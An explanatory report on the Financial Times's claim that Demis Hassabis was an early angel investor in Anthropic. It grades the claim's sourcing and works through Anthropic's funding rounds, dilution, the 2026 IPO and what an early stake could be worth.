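# Demis Hassabis's reported early investment in Anthropic

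## Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In May 2026 the Financial Times reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis emerges as early Anthropic investor* that Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, had invested his own money in Anthropic at an early stage, as an angel investor. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter and did not give the size or date of the investment or say whether he still held it.

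Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence (AI) research unit. It develops the Gemini models, which compete with Anthropic's Claude models. Google is also one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and supplies it with computing power, so Hassabis's reported shares are easy to confuse with Google's far larger investment.

### Hassabis and Google DeepMind

Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, according to Gizmodo. They aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at every kind of mental work. Google bought the company in 2014. The Financial Times puts the price at £400 million, while an Agence France-Presse story published by eNCA, *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (2026), gives $650 million, citing reports from the time. The two figures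 were roughly equal at 2014 exchange rates.

For the next nine years Google had two large AI research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain. It merged them in April 2023 and put Hassabis in charge. The Verge's *Google’s big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team* quotes Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, as saying that Hassabis would lead development of Google's "most capable and responsible general AI" systems. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, a note to staff, Hassabis wrote that the new unit had to work faster and make decisions more simply. The Financial Times describes the merger as a response to OpenAI, whose chatbot ChatGPT had set off the AI boom. Hassabis, who had been running a research laboratory inside Google, became responsible for the models that Google would sell in competition with those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

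In 2024 Hassabis shared the Nobel Prize in chemistry for his work on AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. He also leads Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that DeepMind spun out in 2021.

Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive on 5 August 2026. He became the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and kept his job at Isomorphic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the unit's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as senior vice president. According to staff messages from Pichai and Hassabis, which Google published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development, frontier research and the teams behind the Gemini app, and reports to Pichai. This leaves the unit without its own chief executive, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

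Hassabis told staff that AGI felt close and that he wanted time for "the big picture". Nolan noted that Gemini 3.5 Pro, the next flagship model, was well behind its June launch target and that several senior researchers had left. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described a company struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. The change in Hassabis's role was probably not a sudden reaction to these troubles. Two people familiar with his thinking said he had been handing work to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year and that nobody had forced him out, according to *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026).

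Anthropic did not exist before 2021, and Hassabis ran DeepMind or its successor without a break from 2010 to August 2026. He was therefore in charge of a Google-owned AI laboratory whenever he made the reported investment. His new job still involves Google's AI work, since Pichai told staff that Hassabis would go on advising Kavukcuoglu's teams "across models and research".

### Amodei and Anthropic

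Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was previously vice-president of research at OpenAI. His sister Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, was OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy. They left and founded Anthropic in 2021 with a group of colleagues. Accounts differ on the group's size: AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counts the siblings and at least nine others, whereas Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports seven founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus, filed with the US securities regulator before a public sale of shares, also gives a total of seven, naming the Amodeis and mentioning five other co-founders. The larger number presumably includes early employees who were not founders.

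Several of them had worked on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, and on scaling laws, which describe how a model improves as its size, training data and computing power grow. They set Anthropic up as a public benefit corporation, which the law requires to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly, for the long-term benefit of humanity.

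When Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, Dario Amodei said that the company expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term". Neither Claude nor Gemini was on the market yet. Anyone who invested in Anthropic that year was backing a small research group interested in AI safety, and commercial rivalry with Google was at most a possibility.

Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini now compete directly. Both are large language models, which write text and computer code, answer questions, and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Each company offers its models through an app and sells access to software developers, who build them into their own products. The companies compete most for business customers, such as a bank that wants a model to write its software or answer its customers' questions. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reported that Anthropic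 has concentrated on businesses, and Pichai told staff in August that Gemini was in high demand among developers and businesses.

### Angel investors, funding rounds and dilution

An angel investor is an individual who invests their own money in a young company, usually in return for a small share of it. Venture capital firms make similar investments on a larger scale, mostly with other people's money. An angel seldom helps run the company and may wait years for a return, which comes when somebody buys the shares or the company lists them on a stock exchange. Many start-ups fail, so angels often get no return.

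Start-ups raise larger sums in funding rounds, each time selling a batch of new shares at an agreed price. Investors call the first large round Series A and the next Series B. Anthropic raised $124 million in its Series A in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. The company also listed James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and unnamed "others" as participants. Most of the named investors were individuals, as angel investors typically are, so a person whom the press calls an angel investor in Anthropic could have bought shares before the Series A or as part of it.

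Sam Bankman-Fried, then chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the Series B when Anthropic had around 40 staff. By May 2026 the company had reached Series H, which raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

Every such round causes dilution, a fall in the percentage that existing owners hold. Take an investor with 100 of a company's 10,000 shares, or 1%. If the company issues 2,500 new shares and sells them to other people, the investor still has 100 shares, but out of 12,500, which is 0.8%. When the money raised and the valuation are public, the effect is simple to work out:

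new percentage = old percentage × (1 − money raised ÷ valuation after the round)

Anthropic's Series H raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion including the new money, so the new shares made up about 6.7% of the company. A holder who had 1% before the round and bought none of the new shares had about 0.93% after it. That stake was worth about $9 billion both before the round, when the company was valued at $900 billion, and after it. Dilution reduces the value of an owner's stake only when the company sells new shares for less than they are worth.

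An investor's percentage shrinks a good deal over many funding rounds, because each round reduces what the last one left. If a company sold a tenth of itself in each of eight rounds, an investor who began with 1% would end with 0.43%. These numbers are illustrative, and Anthropic's rounds varied in size. An early investor's original percentage, even if known, is therefore a poor guide to what that investor owns years later.

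An initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, can dilute existing owners in the same way. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026 and filed a public version on 26 October. It set the price at $83 a share on 18 November, and trading began the next day. According to Anthropic, the public had bought 1.127 billion shares by the time the sale closed on 20 November. About 1.103 billion of these were new shares from the company, which diluted all existing shareholders. Existing shareholders sold the other 23.6 million, which caused no dilution because those shares already existed.

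The Financial Times reported that Hassabis was an early investor in Anthropic, but not that he still owns a stake. An early investor could have sold before the IPO. Ian Hogarth, one of Anthropic's first backers, had sold his shares, which cost him at least $10 million according to the headline of a Greek news story, *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic και έχασε τουλάχιστον 10 εκατ. δολάρια* (Kornaraki, 2026).

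### Hassabis's shares and Google's shares

Hassabis is reported to have bought Anthropic shares with his own money, so any profit or loss was his. Google paid for its shares out of company funds, and any profit on them goes to Alphabet and so, indirectly, to Alphabet's shareholders. The Financial Times reported that Google had "separately invested billions of dollars" as part of a partnership in cloud computing and AI.

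Much more is public about Google's ties to Anthropic than about Hassabis's reported stake. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) took both percentages from estimates of post-IPO holdings in Anthropic's prospectus. Google was also one of seven companies that together bought about $26 billion of additional shares at the IPO price, in a private sale alongside the offering. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, described the two cloud companies as renting chips to Anthropic and reselling its models while also selling AI that competes with them. The size and purchase price of Hassabis's stake are not public, and the stake itself was not publicly known until May 2026.

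Hassabis's shares may also differ in kind from Google's. Google holds Class N stock, which Anthropic issues mainly to strategic business partners. Class N shares have the same economic rights as the ordinary Class A shares that the public bought, but generally no vote. It is unknown which class Hassabis received, if he still had shares by then. The class would make little difference to who controls Anthropic. A company that the seven co-founders own holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, can generally elect a majority of the board.

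Google's investment in Anthropic does not make it more likely that Hassabis bought shares, and his purchase, if it happened, would not be evidence that Google knew of it or approved. Google's holding would be the same size even if he had since sold all his shares. A rise in Anthropic's share price would make Google's investment more valuable, but Hassabis would profit through his reported stake only if he still owned it.

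### Timeline, 2010 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2010 | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind in London. |
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind. |
| 2021 | The Amodeis and five other former OpenAI employees found Anthropic. |
| 28 May 2021 | Anthropic announces its Series A round of $124 million. |
| April 2023 | Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain and puts Hassabis in charge. |
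| 2024 | Hassabis shares the Nobel Prize in chemistry. |
| May 2026 | The Financial Times reports that Hassabis was an angel investor in Anthropic. |
| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic announces its Series H round of $65 billion. |
| 1 June 2026 | Anthropic submits a confidential draft of its prospectus. |
| 5 August 2026 | Hassabis gives up the chief executive title at Google DeepMind; Kavukcuoglu takes over daily operations. |
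| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic files its prospectus publicly. |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange, after an IPO at $83 a share. |
| 20 November 2026 | The IPO closes, along with the private sale of Class N stock to Google and six other companies. |
| December 2026 | Hassabis is chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet; Anthropic is a listed company. |

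## What the Financial Times reported and how well it is supported

The Financial Times published its article on Tuesday 19 May 2026. Most of it is about Hassabis's influence on the AI industry through researchers who left DeepMind to start companies and DeepMind executives who rose within Google. The headline is about his investment in Anthropic, but only the first two of about twenty short paragraphs describe it. No other news organisation appears to have reported the investment from its own sources, so almost all the evidence for it is in those two paragraphs.

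### The article's claims and their sources

The newspaper attributed its central claim, that Hassabis was an angel investor in Anthropic, to "people familiar with the matter". Journalists use this phrase for sources they believe know the facts but have agreed not to name, such as an employee, another investor or a lawyer. The plural implies at least two people. The newspaper did not explain how they knew, whether they had documents or why they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the stake "previously undisclosed", which suggests its reporters had not found it in any earlier filing, book or interview.

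The remark that Dario Amodei considers Hassabis a role model came from "people close to the company", meaning Anthropic. Such people could well know who the first shareholders were, but it is unclear whether they also told the newspaper about the stake. The remark itself is not evidence that Hassabis invested, since Amodei could admire him without having taken his money.

Some of the surrounding facts are easier to check. The newspaper gave no source for Google's investments in Anthropic, but Anthropic has announced that it sold shares to Google. The article also put Anthropic's recent valuation at $900 billion, which matches the company's value before the new money in its Series H round, announced nine days after the article. Other outlets were already using that figure, so the match is only weak evidence that the newspaper's private sources were good.

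The Financial Times cited PitchBook and Dealroom, two companies that keep databases of private investments, for its figures on start-ups founded by former DeepMind staff. It gave no source for several other angel investments that it attributed to Hassabis.

Two people spoke on the record at some length. Matt Clifford, co-founder of the start-up incubator Entrepreneurs First and a longtime associate of Hassabis, said that Hassabis had "a huge amount of soft power at Google and beyond". Tantum Collins, a former DeepMind researcher and White House official who is now starting an AI company in London, said that DeepMind had shown others how to build a business on AI research. The newspaper quoted neither of them on Anthropic, so their comments support the article's account of Hassabis's influence but not the claim about his shares. Clifford is not a disinterested source even on Hassabis's influence,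 because Hassabis is an angel investor in Entrepreneurs First.

The newspaper also printed a statement from "the company", evidently Google, which said it was "impressive to see Google DeepMind alumni building impactful new ventures". The statement does not mention Anthropic or Hassabis's investments. The article also lacks the usual line that Hassabis, Google or Anthropic declined to comment on the stake, and gives no indication that the newspaper asked them.

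The Financial Times probably asked for comment on the claim before publishing it. Reporters normally put such claims to the people they concern, and Google's press office evidently knew that an article on DeepMind was coming. If Google also knew about the claim, it had a chance to deny it before publication, and the newspaper printed no denial. In that case, the lack of a denial supports the report only slightly, because companies seldom discuss their executives' private investments, whether a story is right or wrong.

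Anonymous sources can provide much more detail than this. In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, owned about 1% of Anthropic, in a story The Straits Times ran as *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt’s 1% Anthropic stake* (2026). Bloomberg did not name its sources either, but explained that they were not authorised to discuss private matters. The sources said Schmidt had invested tens of millions of dollars in the Series A round. Bloomberg added that it was unclear whether he had sold any shares, and that he and Anthropic had declined to comment.

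The bigger difference is that Anthropic named Schmidt as a Series A investor in its own 2021 announcement, so only the details of his investment depend on anonymous sources. The claim that Hassabis invested at all depends on them.

### What remains unknown

The Financial Times did not report several facts that anyone would need in order to judge how much the investment mattered:

- How much Hassabis invested, and what percentage of Anthropic he received.
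- When he invested, and so whether Anthropic was still only a research group or already a competitor of Google.
- Which funding round he took part in, if any, and what price he paid.
- Whether he bought the shares in his own name, through a company or trust of his own, or through a fund that somebody else managed. In a fund of that kind the manager might have chosen Anthropic without consulting him.
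- Whether he still held any shares when the article appeared, or has held any since.
- Whether Google knew about the investment, and whether it gave permission.

The term "angel investor" suggests an early purchase and a fairly modest sum, but journalists use it loosely. KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters list published in October 2026, calls Jaan Tallinn an angel investor, although he led the Series A. The term could therefore describe an investment by Hassabis of anywhere from a few thousand dollars to many millions.

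The article's wording doesn't settle whether Hassabis still holds the shares either. The newspaper wrote that he "was" an angel investor in Anthropic, but that he "is also" one in businesses founded by former colleagues. The past tense could mean that he had sold, but it probably refers to the time of the purchase, as people often say that somebody "was an early investor" in a company whose shares that person still owns. The newspaper also wrote of a "stake", which usually means shares that somebody holds now.

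### How other outlets retold the story

Other outlets soon repeated the claim. TelecomLive's *Nobel-winning AI giant Demis Hassabis was early Anthropic investor* credited the Financial Times and noted that its sources were unnamed. Semafor wrote that Hassabis "was reported to be" an early investor and treated the news as a sign of how concentrated power is in the AI industry. Neither outlet gave a sum, date or funding round, and neither quoted Hassabis, although Google was holding its annual developer conference that week. Both were repeating the Financial Times report, so the three stories provide only one source for the investment.

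Retellings can also introduce errors. Jones, in *Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind’s CEO and founder*, kept the reference to people familiar with the matter but gave the price Google paid for DeepMind as about $400 million, when the Financial Times had given that figure in pounds. The error has no bearing on the Anthropic stake, but it arose in a single retelling.

Jones also suggested a motive, writing that Hassabis had "made some strategic moves about his exposure to AI upside". On this reading, Hassabis bought the shares as a hedge, so that he would profit even if a rival of Google's won. The Financial Times reported nothing about why he invested. He might have wanted to support research on AI safety, help people he respected, or make money. It is hard to favor one explanation without knowing when he invested. If it was in 2021, hedging against Anthropic's commercial success would have taken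 unusual foresight.

The Financial Times did not name a funding round, so any claim that Hassabis invested in the Series A needs the same caution. He may have been among the unnamed "others" in Anthropic's 2021 announcement, but nobody has published evidence that he was.

### Later comment and silence

By early December 2026 no public confirmation or denial from Hassabis, Google or Anthropic had come to light.

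Hassabis spoke in public after the article appeared, at the Cannes advertising festival in June, where Reed Albergotti of Semafor asked him about losing two prominent researchers to competitors. They were John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with him, and Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Hassabis replied that Google had won its share of the contest for talent and still had the broadest pool of researchers in the industry. The account focuses on hiring and on why he thinks AI must learn about the physical world, rather than on his investments.

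None of the news reports on the stake cites Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis as a source for it.

The silence is somewhat more likely if the report is true than if it is false. If Hassabis had never invested in Anthropic, he or Google could have ended the story with a one-sentence denial. Google had some reason to do so, since the head of its AI laboratory appeared to have a financial interest in a competitor. If the report was true, confirming it would have invited questions about how much he owned and whether Google had approved. Still, people sometimes ignore false stories about their finances, particularly flattering ones, and this one portrayed Hassabis as an influential man who had spotted a successful company early.

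Anthropic had another reason to keep quiet, as it submitted the confidential draft of its prospectus less than two weeks after the article. US securities rules restrict what a company may say to promote its shares before selling them to the public, so lawyers generally advise companies at that stage to avoid unnecessary comments about investors.

Reuters's October list of Anthropic's key investors included two individuals, Tallinn and Schmidt, but not Hassabis. His absence is at most weak evidence against the Financial Times report, because the list was limited to the most important backers and a small angel investment would not have belonged on it. Most of the others listed were companies and investment firms that had put in hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

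The report is more likely right than wrong. The newspaper had more than one source for a simple factual claim about a prominent person who could easily have denied it. The claim also fits what is publicly known about Anthropic's early investors, who included other wealthy people from the technology industry, one of them a former head of Google. The report could still be an honest mistake. A source might have mistaken an investment through someone else's fund for a personal purchase, or known of an offer to invest that came to nothing.

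### What a US prospectus discloses about shareholders

When Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, outsiders could for the first time read a detailed official account of who owned it. A prospectus does not contain a full list of shareholders, however. Under US securities rules, a company must give the names and holdings of:

- its directors and most senior executives;
- anyone who beneficially owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares;
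- shareholders who are selling shares in the offering, with some exceptions for small sellers.

A beneficial owner is whoever has the power to vote or sell the shares, even if another name is on the company's register. Shares in a trust that Hassabis controlled would therefore count as his, but shares held by a venture capital fund in which he was only an investor normally would not.

Hassabis is not a director or executive of Anthropic, and he is very unlikely to have owned enough to pass the 5% disclosure threshold. At the May 2026 valuation, 5% of the company was worth about $48 billion. Even Schmidt reportedly owned only 1%. An angel investor who kept his shares could therefore own a very valuable stake without the company having to name him.

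The disclosure rules for sellers are more likely to reveal a smaller investor. In the first public version of the prospectus, Anthropic referred to the "selling stockholders identified in this prospectus". A company must state how many shares each individually listed seller owned before the offering, is selling, and will own afterwards. If Hassabis sold shares in the IPO under his own name, his listing could prove that he had invested and show how many shares he held. Neither EconoTimes nor KSL mentions him in its coverage of the filing.

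Few early investors can have sold much in the IPO. Existing shareholders supplied only about 2% of the shares that the public bought, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) put their proceeds at about $2 billion. EconoTimes described a preliminary offering of 825 million shares from Anthropic and existing shareholders combined. The final offering had 980 million, excluding the underwriters' option to buy more, and all of the added shares came from Anthropic. Most early shareholders therefore either kept their shares through the IPO or had sold them before it.

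Even a stockholder who sells shares may not be named in the table. Companies often combine small sellers into a single line, such as "all other selling stockholders", when the group as a whole owns less than 1% of the shares. A table without Hassabis's name would therefore not quite prove that he sold nothing. It would be even weaker evidence about whether he had ever invested, because the table would look the same if he had kept a small stake, sold it years earlier or never bought one.

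Anthropic also filed contracts with the prospectus. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, counted 33 exhibits, including an investors' rights agreement. Private companies use these agreements with shareholders to settle matters like access to financial information and the right to have shares registered for public sale. They often end with a schedule of the investors who have signed, so an early backer's name might also appear there. But companies can usually leave schedules out of the public copy, and a small investor, or one who had already sold, might not be a party to the current version.

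Hassabis could settle most of these questions by confirming the investment and saying what became of it. Anthropic could do so from its share records. Unless one of them does, or someone publishes documentary evidence, the stake will remain a claim that a reputable newspaper attributed to unnamed sources.

### How well each claim is supported

In the table below, "documented" means a company or an official filing confirms the claim. "Reported" means the claim depends on a news organisation, an outside database or a person's account. "Unknown" means there is no public evidence either way.

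| Claim | Basis | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hassabis was an angel investor in Anthropic | People familiar with the matter, speaking to the Financial Times | Reported |
| Amodei considers Hassabis a role model | People close to Anthropic, speaking to the Financial Times | Reported |
| Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic | Anthropic's announcements and prospectus | Documented |
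| Investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion in May 2026 | Anthropic's Series H announcement | Documented |
| Former DeepMind staff have founded more than a dozen companies since 2021 | PitchBook and Dealroom | Reported |
| Hassabis has wide influence in the AI industry | Clifford's opinion, on the record | Reported |
| Hassabis took part in the Series A | None | Unknown |
| The size, date and price of his investment | None | Unknown |
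| Whether he invested directly or through a fund | None | Unknown |
| Whether he still owns shares | None | Unknown |
| Whether Google knew of the investment or approved it | None | Unknown |

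## How much an early stake in Anthropic could be worth

Nobody outside the deal can work out what Hassabis's reported stake is worth without knowing how much he invested and when. The return on each dollar is easier to estimate because Anthropic's share price in each funding round is public. An investor who put $100,000 into the Series A in May 2021 and kept every share would have had about $32 million at the IPO price of $83. The same sum invested in the Series H, five years later, would have been worth about $141,000 at that price.

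### The Series A and its investors

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's $124 million Series A, had been an early backer of DeepMind, so Hassabis and Anthropic had an investor in common from the start. The other investors in the round included Eric Schmidt and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

Databases disagree about Anthropic's valuation in the round. PitchBook puts it at $461 million, according to the Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. *Anthropic stock*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for private companies' shares, gives an estimate of $623 million based on Anthropic's incorporation papers. At Forge's price of $2.57 a share, the valuations correspond to about 179 million and 242 million shares, so PitchBook may have left out shares that Forge counted, such as those reserved for staff.

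Forge also lists investors by round, with 18 names for the Series A and more than 60 for the Series C in 2023. Hassabis is on neither list, but this is only weak evidence that he stayed out of those rounds. Forge calls those listed "key investors", which a small angel might not be, and he could have invested through a company or fund. The lists also look unreliable, since the Series A list seems to include James McClave twice, once as Jim.

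### Valuations and share prices from 2021 to the IPO

Anthropic split each share into ten on 17 September 2026, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026). The table divides all earlier prices by ten so that they can be compared with later ones. Its last column shows what $100,000 invested at each price would have been worth at the IPO price.

| Round | Date | Valuation after the round | Price per share | Value of $100,000 at $83 a share |
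| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series A | May 2021 | $461 million (PitchBook) or $623 million (Forge) | $0.26 | $32.3 million |
| Series B | By February 2023 | $4.0 billion | $1.12 | $7.4 million |
| Series C | May 2023 | $4.6 billion | $1.12 | $7.4 million |
| Series D, first part | October 2023 | $14.6 billion | $3.00 | $2.8 million |
| Sale to Amazon | November 2024 | $41.1 billion | Up to $5.61 | $1.5 million |
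| Series E | March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $5.61 | $1.5 million |
| Series F | September 2025 | $183 billion | $14.10 | $589,000 |
| Series G | February 2026 | $380 billion | $25.91 | $320,000 |
| Series H | May 2026 | $965 billion | $58.90 | $141,000 |
| IPO | November 2026 | About $1.5 trillion | $83.00 | $100,000 |

The private share prices come from Forge. Its date for the Series B is probably that of paperwork Anthropic filed after receiving the money, since FTX, whose chief executive led the round, went bankrupt in November 2022.

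Most of the rise in dollar terms came after March 2025, as Anthropic's sales grew rapidly. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the growth in customers partly to Claude Code, the company's programming tool. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Strong demand let Anthropic price its shares above the original range of $70 to $78. The IPO still valued the company below the $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion that investors had called fair in October, according to Bloomberg.

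A company's valuation can rise without making its existing shareholders richer. According to Forge's figures, Anthropic's valuation rose by half between the sale to Amazon in November 2024 and the Series E four months later, but the top price stayed at $5.61 a share. The valuation rose because there were more shares.

Two other reports fit Forge's prices. *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Series E investors had about 15 times their money after the IPO. That matches the rise in the share price from $5.61 to $83, not the roughly 24-fold growth in the company's valuation. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported before the IPO that each co-founder had about 240 million shares. At $14 billion each, that is about $58 a share, close to the Series H price.

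### Why $83 a share can mean $1.1 trillion or $1.5 trillion

A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, which can be counted in more than one way. The narrower count includes only existing shares. Lichtenberg reported from the final prospectus that Google's 1.77 billion shares were 13.4% of these, which implies a total of about 13.2 billion. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives figures from the same document of 7.73 billion Class A shares and 5.64 billion Class N shares, or about 13.4 billion in total. The difference is the 147 million extra shares that the underwriters, the banks handling the sale, had an option to buy. At $83 a share, 13.4 billion shares are worth $1.1 trillion.

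The usual $1.5 trillion figure is "fully diluted", as Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) noted, citing CNBC. A fully diluted count adds shares that do not exist yet but that people or companies have a right to receive. Adding up the largest groups gives roughly the right total:

- 13.4 billion existing shares;
- about 1.8 billion shares that staff can buy through stock options, at an average price of $2.91, and about 1.1 billion in other staff awards, both from Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*;
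- about 1.5 billion shares that Amazon would receive if it converted all its remaining notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares.

The sum is about 17.8 billion shares, worth $1.48 trillion at $83.

News stories often switch between the two counts without explanation. Cameron wrote that Anthropic's valuation briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day of trading and "cooled to $1.27 trillion by the close". The first figure must be fully diluted and the second not. The shares fell 13% that day, from $111.50 at the open to $97.17 at the close, which is far too little to explain the change in valuation. On the narrower count, a $2 trillion valuation would need a share price of about $150, and the stock had never reached $125 by the morning of 4 December.

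Private valuations also used the wider share count. Dividing the $965 billion Series H valuation by the round's share price gives about 16.4 billion shares. Comparing that valuation with $1.1 trillion would suggest that Series H investors had gained about 15% by the IPO, but the price of their shares had risen 41%.

### From the company's value to an investor's

When the share price in a round is unknown, the valuation can be used to estimate an investor's return:

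present value = (money invested ÷ valuation after the round) × fraction left after dilution × present value of the company

The first term is the percentage of the company that the investor bought. On Forge's valuation of $623 million, $100,000 bought 0.016% of Anthropic in the Series A. The second term allows for the shares issued since. Adjusted for the split, Anthropic had about 2.4 billion shares after the Series A and about 17.8 billion, fully diluted, after the IPO. About 13.6% of the investor's original percentage was therefore left:

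0.016% × 0.136 × $1.48 trillion = about $32 million

This matches the result from share prices. Forge's conversion terms also support the simpler method, since each Series A share turned into one ordinary share. PitchBook's lower valuation gives the same answer if the 2021 share count is proportionally lower. Combining PitchBook's valuation with Forge's share count would wrongly give about $44 million.

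Ignoring dilution causes a much bigger error. Bloomberg calculated that a $2 trillion valuation would be more than 4,300 times the Series A figure. That is correct for the company as a whole, but an investor's money would have grown far less. At the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion, the company was worth about 3,250 times PitchBook's figure for 2021, but a Series A share had risen only 323-fold.

Funding rounds caused only part of this dilution. The Series G and Series H each cut every existing holder's percentage by less than 8%, but staff options and awards now make up about 16% of the fully diluted count. Convertible notes probably caused much of the dilution too. Alongside the Series H shares at $58.90, Forge lists about 1.6 billion shares at $2.09 and $5.05, adjusted for the split. Nobody could have bought new shares at those prices in May 2026, so these shares probably went to lenders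 who had agreed a conversion price years earlier. Issuing shares at such low prices reduces the value of everyone else's stake as well as their percentage.

### Eric Schmidt's stake as a benchmark

Schmidt's investment offers another way to estimate the return. Bloomberg's sources said that he put tens of millions of dollars into the Series A and owned about 1% of Anthropic in October 2026. Anyone who bought shares in the same round paid the same price and had the same dilution. Dividing the current value of Schmidt's stake by what he paid therefore gives the return for any Series A investor, even if the 2021 valuation is unknown.

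If Anthropic is valued at $1.5 trillion, a 1% stake is worth $15 billion. If Schmidt holds 1%, invested $20 million to $40 million for it, and has not bought or sold shares since, his investment has grown 375 to 750 times. At that rate, $100,000 invested in the same round would now be worth about $37.5 million to $75 million. This is an illustration, not an estimate of Hassabis's wealth, because it is not known how much he invested or in which round.

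Bloomberg did not specify which share count its 1% referred to. On the narrower count, all the results fall by about a quarter:

| | Existing shares only | Fully diluted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of shares | 13.4 billion | About 17.8 billion |
| Value of Anthropic at $83 a share | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Value of a 1% stake | $11 billion | $15 billion |
| $100,000 in the Series A, if Schmidt invested $20 million | $55 million | $75 million |
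| $100,000 in the Series A, if Schmidt invested $40 million | $28 million | $37 million |

Forge's share price helps narrow this range. At the Series A price, 1% of the existing shares would have cost about $34 million, and 1% of the fully diluted total about $46 million. Both are "tens of millions", so Forge's price is consistent with Bloomberg's account. An investment of $20 million would have bought about 0.6% of today's existing shares, which makes the higher results in the table unlikely. The best estimate for a $100,000 investment in the Series A is therefore still about $32 million, near the bottom of the range.

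Schmidt's stake is an imperfect benchmark in other ways. If he had sold some shares by October, his remaining 1% understates the return on his original investment. He may also have bought more later, since Forge lists Innovation Endeavors, one of his investment firms, in both the Series A and the Series C. Counting shares from a later round as part of his original purchase would overstate the Series A return.

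Estimates of private fortunes can also be far off. The same Bloomberg story put each co-founder's wealth at $8 billion at the Series H valuation. Six days later, Lichtenberg used the public prospectus to estimate it at $14 billion.

The possible value of Hassabis's investment varies widely with the amount he invested and the share price he paid. If he bought at the Series A price and kept all his shares, $10,000 would have become about $3.2 million by the IPO, and $1 million would have become about $323 million. At the Series B price, the same sums would have become about $740,000 and $74 million. He could also have invested before the Series A, perhaps at a lower price.

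### When an early investor could sell

All these values assume that the investor never sold. Before the IPO, a shareholder who wanted to sell had to find a private buyer, often through a broker or marketplace such as Forge. Private companies commonly restrict such sales. Some organise tender offers, in which staff or investors can sell shares at a set price.

Selling early could mean giving up large gains. After FTX went bankrupt, its estate sold shares in Anthropic to repay creditors. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* says the estate sold a stake of roughly 8% in 2024 for a reported $884 million. That is less than 5% of the $18.4 billion at which Forge valued Anthropic that March, so the figure probably covers only part of the sale. If the estate received the split-adjusted $3.00 a share that investors were then paying, it sold about 295 million shares for $884 million. Those shares would have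 been worth more than $24 billion at the IPO.

Existing holders sold few shares in the IPO. Most of their remaining shares are under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period after an IPO. Companies and their banks use lock-ups to prevent a rush of sales from pushing down the price. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic had considered longer lock-ups than usual.

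The agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including some that do not exist yet. MarketWatch set out the release schedule from the prospectus:

| Date | Shares released, at most |
| --- | --- |
| First day of trading | 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Shortly after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

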